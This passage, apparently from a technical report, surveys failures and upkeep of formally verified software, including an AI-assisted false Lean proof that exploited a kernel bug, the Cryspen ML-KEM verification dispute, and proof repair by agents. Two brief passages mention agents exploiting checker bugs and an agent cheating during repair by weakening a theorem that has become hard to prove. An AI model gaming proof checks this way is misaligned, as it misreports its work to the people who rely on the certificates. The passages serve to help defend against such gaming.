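"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports bugs in the assumptions, specifications and tools that the proofs relied on, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers a packet twice. The real program sent packets over UDP, which can duplicate them, and a duplicate could make the stored data inconsistent. IronFleet's specification omitted the requirement to carry out each request exactly once. In one of the tool bugs, a prover crashed and the build system reported success.

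Most of the bugs were in places that are easy to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could find 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

HACL\*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, has a similar history. It contains 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that in nine years the developers found two bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, for instance on processors the developers had not tested.

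### A dispute over verified cryptography

Bhargavan works at Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptographic software, and was replying to criticism from the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two Cryspen libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. He uses the title for a gap between what developers claim to have verified and what they have verified. He blames such gaps on poor communication about the verification boundary, the line between code covered by proofs and code that people trust without proof.

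Nine of the thirteen were in unverified code. One of these caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, which keeps renewing the app's encryption keys in a way meant to withstand quantum computers. The failures occurred because versions of the code for different processors handled byte order differently.

Another was an integer overflow, like the binary search bug, in a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs. In release builds, the counter silently returned to 0 when it passed its maximum of 4,294,967,295. The encryption then reused a number that must never occur twice with the same key, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

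The other four were in the specifications and proofs. They came to light in stages. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, published its first findings on February 5, 2026. A week later, Bhargavan replied that the bugs known so far were in unverified code, which he said needs careful review and testing. He listed the compilers, verification tools and system libraries among the things users have to trust. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that he would be very interested in one.

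Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen) answered with three faults in the verification of the quantum-resistant scheme ML-KEM. The simplest concerns rounding. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this with division that rounds down, if it first adds half the divisor:

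(x × 3,329 + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

For x = 1 and d = 4, this is 3,337 / 16, which rounds down to 208. Cryspen's specification always added 1,664, the right number for the shortening step, so it gave 4,993 / 16, which rounds down to 312. Symbolic Software wrote that the two formulas disagree on every input, which is slightly too strong, since both give 0 for x = 0 and d = 11.

The code that users ran had the right formula, so it did not meet its specification, which had the wrong one. Trying to prove that the code met the specification would have exposed the error, but the project's build system was set to accept that part without checking the proof.

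The second fault was also in the specification, which left out a conversion step in encryption that the code performed correctly. The third was a lemma that falsely stated that a function for reading 12-bit numbers returns only 0 or 1, when its results go up to 4,095. F\*, the verifier, would have rejected the lemma, but the build system skipped the proofs of modules marked as slow unless somebody changed a setting. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script that changed it. The project's status page listed the file containing the lemma as fully verified, and Bhargavan had written that Cryspen reverified all code before accepting any change.

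Symbolic Software sells security audits and wrote angrily, but anyone can check these three faults in the public files. Bhargavan was right in one respect, because the running code was correct in all three cases. But that is little help to someone who reuses the certificate, since a later proof could rely on the false lemma and reach a wrong conclusion.

Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's work with AWS's verified cryptographic library. He found the same types of failure in both, but found that AWS managed them better by systematically documenting the limits of its proofs, rerunning the proofs automatically and stating clearly what they covered.

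### When the proof is about a different program

Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust code into F\* in 35 steps, and nobody has proved that these steps preserve the code's meaning. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* tests this translation with five small programs written for the purpose. In each, the translated version either differs from the Rust program or leaves out something essential to security. F\* still fully verified three of the five translations.

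One of the three implements a cipher that rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F\* library's rotation function had no postcondition, so the verifier could establish only that the result was a 32-bit number. A program that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would also have passed verification. Ordinary tests with known answers would catch this mistake, so they are still worth running.

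The translated version can also handle overflow differently from the compiled program. In the translated version, an addition that overflows stops the program, as it does in Rust's default debug builds. In release builds, which users normally run, the result wraps around by default. This makes no difference as long as every caller meets the precondition. But if an unverified caller breaks it and the addition overflows, the release build returns a wrong result where the translated version would have stopped.

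These programs are demonstrations, not vulnerabilities in deployed software. Symbolic Software confirmed that hax works as intended for simple arithmetic and for loops with a fixed range. But users of a component still need to know which language features hax translates faithfully.

### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

Proof checkers have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians had neither proved nor disproved. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof was wrong.

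On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", a contradiction, and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

The bug was in how Lean's kernel checked definitions of data types. A Lean type can have parameters, such as "numbers" in "list of numbers". When one type occurs inside the definition of another, the kernel builds and checks an auxiliary type. If a parameter did not appear in any of the type's fields, it was missing from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could therefore hide an invalid expression in that parameter. According to Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the expression in Kumar's file applied an operation for one kind of data structure to a value of an unrelated kind.

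Normal Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source files rejects such an expression. An attacker had to write a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. Comparator did not prevent this attack when it relied on Lean's own kernel, according to Lean's release notes (2026). It had blocked another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and which was fixed a week earlier (Lean, 2026).

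Other checkers gave mixed results:

- A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted Kumar's file. It did not have the same bug. It checked the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped, but a separate bug made it miss what was wrong with the hidden expression.
- The newest version of nanoda rejected the file, because its developer had fixed that other bug a few days before.
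- Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developer had copied this part of the design.

De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the attack needed two different bugs, but that users have to keep both checkers up to date. Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, is more sceptical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares such a checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when the first one does.

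Two days later, de Moura reported better evidence for independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to search for further bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. This partly answers Paulson, because nanoda would have stopped attacks that used those bugs. However, Selsam found them by searching, not because nanoda had rejected somebody's proof.

Nobody has shown that an agent would exploit such a bug on its own initiative. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has seen agents do so only when asked. Even so, a store of components may have to recheck thousands of certificates after each kernel bug.

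A faulty tool can also mislead users even when the kernel is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with the check marks that Lean displays for a correct one. The cause was a bug outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had this bug.

### Ways to reduce the trusted base

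Paulson's preferred remedy is a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the July bug was in those rules. Isabelle's developers instead build such types out of a few basic rules, so a mistake in building them makes a proof fail and cannot let a false theorem through. This is more work for the developers, and Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Isabelle also doesn't normally store complete proofs, so a recipient has to rerun the proof script in Isabelle and can't give a finished proof to an independent checker.

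Lean's developers have added more checkers and begun to verify them. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) had already exposed one soundness bug, but its proof did not yet cover the data types involved in the July bug. Breitner first tried to write a checker that justifies each of its steps in a simpler logic. It checked much of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

Breitner's next attempt, con-leche, was the first Lean checker written in Lean to come with a proof that it is consistent. According to De Moura (2026), *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts corresponds to something in ordinary set theory. A proof of "False" has no such counterpart, so con-leche cannot accept one as long as set theory is free of contradictions.

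Two weak points remain. Lean's original kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could also make con-leche behave differently from the program in the proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both compilers, so checking a proof with both versions gives much better protection.

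This extra safety takes little computing time for libraries of moderate size. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds, and executes fewer instructions than the original kernel. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it. But de Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to developments such as Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

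Compilers are harder to remove from the trusted base if the software has to be fast. CompCert, the verified C compiler, has a proof that covers every program it compiles. When a reader of microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* asked in 2021 why the seL4 team had not used CompCert, microkerneldude replied that the part that reads source code was unverified and could cause bugs, and that CompCert optimises operating system code much less well than GCC, the usual compiler.

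The seL4 team kept GCC and checked its output instead. *Proof that seL4 enforces integrity established for RISC-V* describes how the team proved that the machine code behaves exactly as the C code does, and therefore meets the same specification. Another proof shows that under this specification no application can change data without permission, so the same is true of the machine code. The comparison between C and machine code covers only one compiled program, so the team has to repeat it whenever the code or the compiler's output changes.

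A proof about machine code can be trusted only as far as its model of the machine is accurate. The xv6 proof uses a model from RISC-V International, the organisation that maintains the processor standard. This model can run programs, so testers can run the same instructions on it and on a real chip and compare the results. Such tests cover only some instructions in some situations. An operating system is harder to test this way because its responses depend on timing, available memory and other programs.

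### Naming the property

Keles wants people to stop using the term "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program have been proved. He argues that the term used to work because verification took so much effort. When a team called CompCert or seL4 verified, others could assume that the theorem was worth proving, because the team's reputation depended on it, other experts had reviewed the work, and people had built further systems on it. Even so, CompCert and seL4 had bugs. He roughly guesses that AI has increased the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, so nobody can review it all with the same care.

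A bug report is easier to check than a proof, because a person can repeat the steps and see the program fail. A proof covers every possible case, so a mistake in a definition, a model or the checker can invalidate all of it, and such mistakes are hard to see. Some software also has no single definition of correctness. A database can have a precise specification, but much of what makes a user interface good is a matter of taste.

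Bhargavan also wants precise claims and began revising Cryspen's documentation during the dispute. The Ethereum Foundation made recommendations on the same subject after people found gaps in the verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces short proofs that a program ran correctly.

A precise claim about one of OSS-Verify's libraries might read: "On every input below 64 MB, this RISC-V build of the harness ends without a memory error or failed assertion, assuming the listed models of the processor and Linux are correct." An agent looking for a component could then see that the proof doesn't cover an x86 build, multiple threads, or calls the harness doesn't make.

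## Keeping proofs valid when code, requirements or tools change

A precise claim about a component can be true on the day somebody stores it and still mislead a user two years later. Four kinds of change can cause this. Here is how each would look for the binary search that finds log entries:

| What changes | Example | What the next build shows |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Somebody edits the midpoint formula | The check fails if the old proof does not fit the new code |
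| A dependency or proof tool | The team installs a new version of the verifier | The check may fail although the code is still correct |
| The environment | The server starts rewriting old entries during searches | Nothing |
| The requirement | Users now want the last entry before a given time | Nothing |

The first two kinds of change cause extra work, but people notice them. The last two produce no warning, because a proof checker compares only the code, specification and proof. None of these has changed, so it accepts the proof as before. Ariane 5's new trajectory was a change of the third kind. A changed requirement leads to specification drift, a growing mismatch between the stored specification and what users now need. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, calls the fit between a specification and its purpose "entirely separate" from whether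 the code meets the specification. That fit depends on the outside world, so a better proof tool can do little about it.

The first two kinds can also go unnoticed. If a build skips slow proofs, as Cryspen's did, no one notices when one of them fails. If a component calls an unverified library whose specification is trusted, a new version of that library may behave differently while the specification and every proof stay the same.

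### From Kyber to ML-KEM

Kyber lets two parties agree on a secret key and is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The sender uses the receiver's public key to produce a secret key and a ciphertext, and the receiver recovers the same secret key from the ciphertext. *Formally verifying Kyber Episode IV* (Almeida and Pacheco, 2023) presented the first formally verified implementations of Kyber. Its specification closely followed the description Kyber's designers had submitted to NIST, the US standards agency.

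NIST had selected Kyber but altered it before making it a standard under the name ML-KEM. It published a draft on August 24, 2023, and the Federal Register (2024) announced the final version, FIPS 203, the following August. An appendix to NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism*, the text of the standard, lists the differences that affect results:

| Kyber | ML-KEM | What has to change in a verified version |
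|---|---|---|
| The secret key depends on a hash of the ciphertext | It does not | Specification, code and proofs for both sender and receiver, and any security proof |
| The sender hashes its random number before using it | The sender uses it directly | The sender's part |
| The secret key can have any length | It has 256 bits | The sender's and receiver's parts |
| No explicit check of the public key | Somebody must check that its numbers are in range | A new requirement, with code and a proof |
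| Key generation is the same for all three security levels | Each level generates different keys from the same seed | Key generation |

The first difference alone makes the two schemes incompatible. If one phone runs verified Kyber code and another runs ML-KEM, they derive different secret keys from the same ciphertext and cannot read each other's messages. The proof checker still accepts every proof about the Kyber code, because the code does what Kyber's designers described.

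The check of the public key shows how a new requirement can make old code unacceptable. A public key consists of numbers from 0 to 3,328, each stored in 12 bits, which can hold values up to 4,095. A faulty or hostile sender could therefore store 3,330. Code that reduces the number modulo 3,329 treats it as 1 and continues, but the standard requires the program to reject the key. A proof that the old code meets the old specification does not show that the code rejects such keys.

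None of the listed differences affects the polynomial arithmetic that makes up much of the scheme. Theorems about the arithmetic functions therefore remained true and useful, provided they were separate lemmas.

In *Formally verifying Kyber Episode V*, Almeida, Arranz Olmos and colleagues (2024) describe how they adapted their proofs that their implementations compute the right results, as the move from Kyber to ML-KEM required. They also wrote a machine-checked security proof, which the Kyber project had lacked, partly to make sure that NIST's changes were safe. This work targeted the draft standard. When they presented it on August 21, 2024, a week after the final standard was announced, they listed updating to the final version as future work.

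The draft and final versions of the ML-KEM standard differ in two ways that matter for proofs. ML-KEM expands a short seed into a matrix, and the draft accidentally swapped the row and column numbers used in that step. Four days after the draft came out, Hoerder (2023), in *Question about Ahat_transposed in ML-KEM / Kyber*, asked about the change because it seemed to break compatibility with Kyber. Moody (2024), in *Updates for FIPS 203*, announced in April that NIST would restore the old order. Code proved to follow the draft exactly would therefore have used the wrong matrix.

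The second difference came from a reply to Moody's post. Samuel Lee of Microsoft pointed out that one seed produced closely related keys at different security levels. For example, the 2-by-2 matrix of the smallest version was part of the 3-by-3 matrix of the next. If a badly written program expanded one stored seed at two levels, an attacker could learn more about the secrets than either public key reveals. Lee proposed mixing in a byte that identifies the level, which would add almost no overhead, and the final standard separates the levels. This small change to the specification meant that every earlier proof about key generation applied to an obsolete function.

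Verified code has since caught up with the standard. Apple, for instance, has published its ML-KEM code with proofs that it conforms to FIPS 203. The drift was easy to spot because NIST announced each change and published a list. Most requirements have no such public record. For example, a company that changes its refund policy does not notify the author of a verified billing function.

### What changes cost seL4

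When the code itself changes, the main question is how much of the proof somebody has to redo. The seL4 team reported three examples in 2009:

| Change to the kernel | Size | Work to restore the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that performs a short, fixed sequence of existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Several new system calls, with page tables and address spaces for ARM processors | Changed about 12% of the existing prototype code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the earlier proof effort |
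| Reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |

The third change was small in lines of code but took a lot of proof work because it broke existing invariants. seL4 controls access through capabilities, and its proof relied on strict conditions for creating and deleting them. The kernel creates a reply capability while delivering a message and deletes it right after use. The team therefore had to prove those conditions in many new places. Some did not hold there, so the team had to change invariants and prove again that the whole kernel preserves them.

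The number of changed lines is thus a poor guide to how much work it takes to keep the proofs valid. A reviewer can judge this better by checking which invariants the change breaks and how many functions rely on them. The first change broke no invariants because it only combined operations that already preserved them.

These figures predate AI agents, which could now do much of the work of repairing individual proof steps. Agents would help less with deciding what the new invariant should be, and the xv6 researchers were still closely involved in that kind of design work.

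### Proofs that fail after harmless edits

Proofs in SMT-based verifiers can break after harmless edits because solvers search using heuristics whose results can depend on the order of the formulas or the names of the variables. Renaming a variable may therefore cause the proof of an unchanged function to time out.

Mariposa, a 2023 tool, measures this instability. It takes a solver query, produces many versions with the same meaning, and counts how many the solver can prove within a time limit. A query is unstable if the solver proves some versions but not others.

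*Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* includes reassuring Mariposa results for several Verus projects. In IronKV, a system that stores data under keys, all 363 original queries were stable. In Splinter, a larger storage system, 5 of 1,472 (0.34%) were unstable. At Splinter's rate, however, a large library with 49,280 proof obligations, the size of Philipp's SPARK project, would still contain about 167 unstable ones.

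Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran a broader test with two solvers, Z3 and cvc5. They took queries from three sources:

- bounded model checking, which looks for errors in a finite model of a program,
- symbolic execution, which follows a program with symbols in place of actual inputs, and
- the 2025 competition for SMT solvers.

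They took two samples from each source, one random and one of hard queries, on which at least one of the solvers had timed out. They then shuffled the assertions in each query, which does not change its meaning, and produced 60,000 versions in all.

They counted a query as unstable in either of two cases. If the solver finished every version, the standard deviation of the running times had to be at least as large as their mean. If it ran out of time on some versions, its success rate had to lie between 5% and 95%. Both tests allowed for statistical error. These are the shares of unstable queries:

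| Source | Random, Z3 | Random, cvc5 | Hard, Z3 | Hard, cvc5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 8% | 6% | 29% | 9% |
| Symbolic execution | 0% | 9% | 1% | 7% |
| Competition | 5% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

In some cases, the solver needed nearly 16 minutes for the original query and almost no time for a reordered version. Among queries that the solver always finished, harder ones tended to vary more. The percentages don't carry over directly to Dafny or Verus, whose queries look different and usually have much shorter time limits than the 20 minutes in this test.

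A few unstable obligations are enough to disrupt a project. If a component has five, and each independently fails after one in five harmless edits, about 67% of those edits will break at least one proof. Developers who see these failures every day may start to ignore all proof failures, including those caused by real bugs.

A store can reduce the problem by testing stability before it admits a component. It would shuffle each query, as Evans and colleagues did, and have the agent add hints wherever the order changes the outcome. Other researchers remove facts that a proof does not need, or rewrite queries into a standard form before passing them to the solver.

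The store could also keep the old version of the solver for old proofs. This avoids breakage, like the drop in success rate that *ExVerus* found after a Verus update, but it keeps any soundness bugs that the developers have since fixed. The store should therefore run both versions only until all the proofs pass with the new one, then drop the old one.

### Moving proofs to a new data type

Proof repair means adapting an existing proof after the code, specification or proof tool has changed. Proofs often need repair because the way a program represents its data has changed. Suppose a verified library stores a length of time as a pair (h, m) of hours and minutes, with m below 60, and its owner decides to store the total number of minutes t instead. Every function and theorem about times uses pairs, so the change breaks all the proofs.

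Ringer, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, developed a method for such cases and built it into Pumpkin Pi, an extension for Rocq. For this example, it works as follows:

1. Two functions connect the old and new types. One turns (h, m) into 60h + m. The other divides t by 60 and returns the quotient and remainder.
2. A proof shows that each function undoes the other. For example, (2, 5) becomes 125, and 125 becomes (2, 5) again.
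3. The tool goes through the old functions, theorems and proof terms. Wherever they build a pair, it puts 60h + m, and wherever they take a pair apart, it puts the division by 60.
4. Rocq's kernel checks the result.

For example, a function might add one hour by turning (h, m) into (h + 1, m), with a theorem that this leaves the minutes unchanged. After the replacement, the function splits t minutes into h hours and m minutes and returns 60(h + 1) + m, which equals t + 60. For 125 it returns 185, or three hours and five minutes. The old proof used only the fact that the second part of (h + 1, m) is m. The new proof also uses the fact from step 2 that dividing 60(h + 1) + m by 60 leaves remainder m when m is below 60.

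After repair, the library no longer refers to pairs, so the owner can delete the old type. Proof transfer, by contrast, keeps the old type and converts values between it and the new one.

The method needs a one-to-one match between the values of the two types. If the new type also stored seconds, many new values would correspond to one old value, and converting a new value to the old type and back would lose its seconds. In *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences*, Viola, Fan and Ringer (2023) extended the tool to types in which different values count as the same, as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 do. In *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences*, Kavvos and Ringer (2026) worked out mathematically which changes such tools can handle. They also found that repair does not depend on univalence, an axiom under which equivalent types are equal, so the method can work in logics that contradict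 this axiom, such as Lean's.

### Repair by agents

An agent can attempt a repair even when the old and new versions don't match exactly. As with a first proof, it reads the error, changes the proof and tries again. *Proofs Promptly*, by Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, describes agents that moved existing proofs to new frameworks, among other tasks. Three experts working with agents for two weeks completed case studies that they estimate would have taken about half a year by hand. The paper calls this account anecdotal, and the account mixes repair with writing new verified code.

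Kan and colleagues' agent succeeded more clearly at a related task, proving all 72 lemmas from the unfinished Lean translation of Iris. This suggests that moving well-structured proofs to another tool is now feasible. But people had already restated those lemmas in Lean. After a typical code change, some of the old lemmas are false, and the agent must first work out which ones and what should replace them.

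Repair also gives an agent a new way to cheat, which is to weaken a theorem that has become hard to prove. When a data type changes, the theorems about it have to change too, so a checker can't insist that the statement stay the same. Ringer's method avoids this because it derives the new statement mechanically from the old one and the two connecting functions. A sensible division of labour is for a tool of this kind to produce the new statements and for an agent to finish any proofs that still fail.

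### Using the old version as the specification

Sometimes the old proof needs no repair. If the new code returns the same results as the old code wherever the precondition holds, it also meets the old specification, as with the processor's division instruction earlier. The old code then serves as the specification for the new code. This suits changes meant to preserve behaviour, such as making code faster, reorganising it or translating it into another language. It also works for code that never had a specification, but the proof then shows only that the behaviour hasn't changed.

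Equivalence can be a stricter requirement than users need. Suppose the old function sorts [31, 21] by last digit and returns [31, 21], while a faster replacement returns [21, 31]. Both results are correctly sorted, but they differ, so the proof of equivalence fails. An equivalent replacement also keeps any bugs in the old version that the specification did not rule out.

Theorem's lf-lean project applied this idea to *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proofs written in Rocq. The goal was to translate its 1,276 definitions and theorem statements into Lean and prove each translation faithful. The steps were:

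1. A tool called rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy.
2. An agent writes the Lean version.
3. A converter turns the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same logic.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the two are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the generated theorem and adds no unapproved assumptions.

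People had to define "equivalent" only once for all 1,276 translations. For data types, it is enough to have a pair of functions that undo each other, such as converting hours to minutes and minutes to hours. This test is too weak for theorem statements, because any two true statements pass it. If a C++ compiler is correct, for example, "True" would count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond.

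The models translated 97% of the statements without help. Of the 39 left, six were especially hard and held up the other 33. People translated those six in about 15 hours, and the models then completed the rest. The models failed whenever they attempted a statement together with more than nine of the statements it depends on, so Theorem gave them finished translations of those earlier statements and had them work on one new statement at a time.

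Theorem estimates that writing the proofs by hand would have taken 2.5 person-years, which would make the project more than 350 times as fast. The comparison is rough because it relies on the productivity of projects like seL4, and a textbook is easier material than a kernel. The project translated the theorems' statements but not their proofs, so someone who wants to use a theorem in Lean knows that its statement is faithful but still has to prove it there.

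This approach makes upkeep easier because the amount of human review does not grow with the number of updates. Once a team has a trusted definition of "behaves the same", agents can optimise or translate a component many times without anyone rereading its specification. The approach cannot help with a change like the one from Kyber to ML-KEM, where the new version has to behave differently.

### An upkeep procedure

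Record each assumption where a program can read it. The verified library mlkem-native has a document that divides its risks into three gaps: between the written standard and the formal specification, between the real system and the formal model, and between the proof and a trustworthy argument. s2n-bignum, a library of verified arithmetic, has a similar document. A change in requirements widens the first gap, a change in the environment the second, and a bug in a proof tool the third. These documents are for human readers. An agent would also need something like this:

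```
component:     ML-KEM-768, sender's part
code:          hash 7c41...
requirement:   FIPS 203, August 2024
assumptions:   input and output buffers do not overlap
                   -> check at every call
               the system's random number generator works
                   -> check at start-up
               instruction timing does not depend on secrets
                   -> review for each new processor
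relies on:     SHA-3 certificate, hash 19ab...
checked with:  versions of the compiler and proof checkers
review by:     June 2027, or when NIST revises FIPS 203
```

The remaining steps use this record:

1. **Recheck on every build.** The build compares the hashes and runs the proof checker on the code it is about to ship. It must fail if it skips a proof. For very large proofs, it can skip the checker as long as the code, specification, proof and tools are all unchanged since the last successful check.
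2. **Monitor assumptions while the program runs.** To check Chapar's assumption that no packet arrives twice, for example, a program can number its packets and report any duplicate. The owner also has to decide in advance what should happen when an assumption fails, since stopping the program may do more harm than continuing.
3. **Review what no program can monitor.** Almeida and colleagues mention KyberSlash, a weakness in Kyber code that leaked secrets through the time a division instruction takes. Functional tests don't reveal such a leak, so somebody has to reconsider the assumption for each new processor.
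4. **Set a date for reviewing the specification.** A review should also follow any change to the document behind it. NIST already plans to correct an issue in FIPS 203 in a future revision. *Dependency-Aware ROM/CBD Correctness Bounds for ML-KEM-768 at the Heuristic Failure Scale* (2026), which proves a limit on how often ML-KEM fails, warns that its theorem will need a new audit if the revision affects the relevant algorithms.
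5. **Withdraw certificates that no longer hold.** The store marks the certificate as withdrawn, gives the reason and notifies everyone who relies on it.

The store finds those users by following the "relies on" entries backwards. Suppose it withdraws the SHA-3 certificate above. The ML-KEM certificate relies on it, a messaging component may rely on ML-KEM, and several applications may use that component. The owners of all of these need to know, even though most never chose SHA-3 themselves. This tracing works only if applications register what they use. The FAA's circular requires developers of aircraft components to arrange such registration. The store can also search public code for files with the same hash, but that misses edited copies.

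How users should respond to a withdrawn certificate depends on why it was withdrawn. If the proof relied on a bug in the checker, the code may well be correct, and rerunning the proof in a repaired checker may be enough to restore the certificate. If an assumption is false on one kind of processor, users of other processors can keep using the code. If the requirement has changed, the old theorem is still true, and a user who has to read data from an old system may need the old version. The store should therefore keep withdrawn certificates available and clearly label them as withdrawn.

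Each build should also check the store's list of withdrawals and stop if one of its components is on it, unless the owner has recorded a reason to continue. A change in the environment or the requirement does not alter the proof checker's result, so an agent reusing the component may learn of the change only through this check.

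## Choosing between reusing, repairing and regenerating a component

An agent whose component has lost its certificate has to decide what to do next. So does an agent that finds a library component that almost fits its program. Both have four options:

1. Reuse the existing code and proof.
2. Repair the code, the proof or both.
3. Keep the specification and generate new code with a new proof.
4. Start afresh with a new specification.

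If the verified search for the first log entry at or after a given time fits the task, reusing it takes the least work. The agent only has to confirm the five conditions for reuse, and it benefits from every fault report from earlier users.

If the log stores times as 64-bit numbers and the search handles only 32-bit ones, the agent can repair the search, since most of its proof doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. Lean (2026) reports that the proofs about Microsoft's SymCrypt adapt when engineers rewrite the code to optimise it for particular processors. Repair is a poor choice if the change breaks invariants that many functions rely on, as reply capabilities did in seL4.

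If the search is correct but too slow, or in the wrong language, the agent can keep the specification, which people have already reviewed, and replace everything else. *UnderPar* (Chen, 2026) suggests that agents can now replace a proof cheaply. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote Lean proofs without changing the theorems, for at most $3 in model charges per problem. The 60 final proofs were 74% shorter and took Lean 80% less work to process. The agents started from working proofs, though, which is easier than starting from the theorem statement alone.

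If users want to find entries by text instead of time, the old specification no longer applies. Somebody has to write a new one, and people have to review it.

### A cost model

The choice between sharing one component and generating a new one for every program depends partly on how many programs will use it. Let

- F be the cost of the first version, including its specification, code, proof and review,
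- m be the cost of upkeep per period, over T periods,
- u be the cost of fitting the component to each use, which includes checking the five conditions, and
- G be the cost of generating and proving a separate component for each use.

For n uses, sharing costs F + mT + nu, and separate components cost nG. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

n > (F + mT) / (G − u),

provided that G exceeds u. If fitting the old component costs as much as making a new one, sharing never pays.

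The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose F is 100 hours of work, m is 5 hours a month for 12 months, u is 4 and G is 30. Then (100 + 60) / (30 − 4) is about 6.2, so sharing pays from the seventh use. If G falls to 15, the result is about 14.5, and sharing pays only from the fifteenth. Here are some other cases, all over 12 months:

| Case | F | m | u | G | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
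| Starting values | 100 | 5 | 4 | 30 | 7 |
| Separate components cost half as much | 100 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| All costs halve | 50 | 2.5 | 2 | 15 | 7 |
| Upkeep and fitting become cheaper too | 100 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| A separate component costs less than fitting the old one | 100 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Sharing never pays |

Cheaper AI can change which option is best only if it lowers some costs by a larger proportion than others. If all costs fall in the same proportion, the common factor cancels out and the best option stays the same.

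The evidence so far suggests that the effort needed for proof is falling much faster than the effort needed for human review. Suppose 20 of the 30 hours in G go into writing and reviewing a specification, and the other 10 into code and proof. If code and proof take a tenth of the time, G falls only to 21 hours. An agent that keeps an existing specification avoids the 20 hours. It needs 1 hour for new code and a new proof, plus 4 to check that the specification fits, for a total of 5. Reusing the old code as well would take 4. With only an hour's difference, new code can be justified even if it runs only modestly faster, though somebody then has to maintain another version.

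Once a component exists, F is already spent. With the starting values, a year of upkeep takes 60 hours and each use saves 26, so three uses a year justify keeping it. Building a component is riskier because n is a forecast. Sharing saves 100 hours if ten programs use the component but loses 56 if only four do. Even experts can misjudge demand. For example, by 2025 no outside user had asked for EverCrypt's automatic choice of implementation.

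### Whether agents use what already exists

These savings are lost if agents rewrite components they could have called. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this with ordinary, unverified Python code. Each of its 75 tasks consisted of five successive requests to extend an existing library. Four models worked on every task in two agent programs, for a total of 3,000 requests. A reference solution for each request showed which existing functions the new code could have called.

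| Average over all agents | First request | Fifth request |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions the agent looked at | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant functions of its own that the agent reused | 83.9% (second request) | 69.1% |
| Tasks with duplicated logic so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Ma and colleagues counted a function as duplicated if the new code didn't call it but did call at least 80% of the functions that it calls. The share of tests passed barely changed from the first request to the fifth, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the duplication.

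The agents often wrote new versions of their own earlier functions, even though they opened at least 98.9% of the relevant ones. In a further experiment with one model, Qwen3.7-plus, Ma and colleagues varied what the instructions included about earlier work. The agent reused 30.0% of its own relevant functions when given no information about them, 29.2% when given their complete source code, and 67.8% when given a short list of their names, inputs, results and behaviour. The instructions with the short list also encouraged reuse, which may explain part of the difference.

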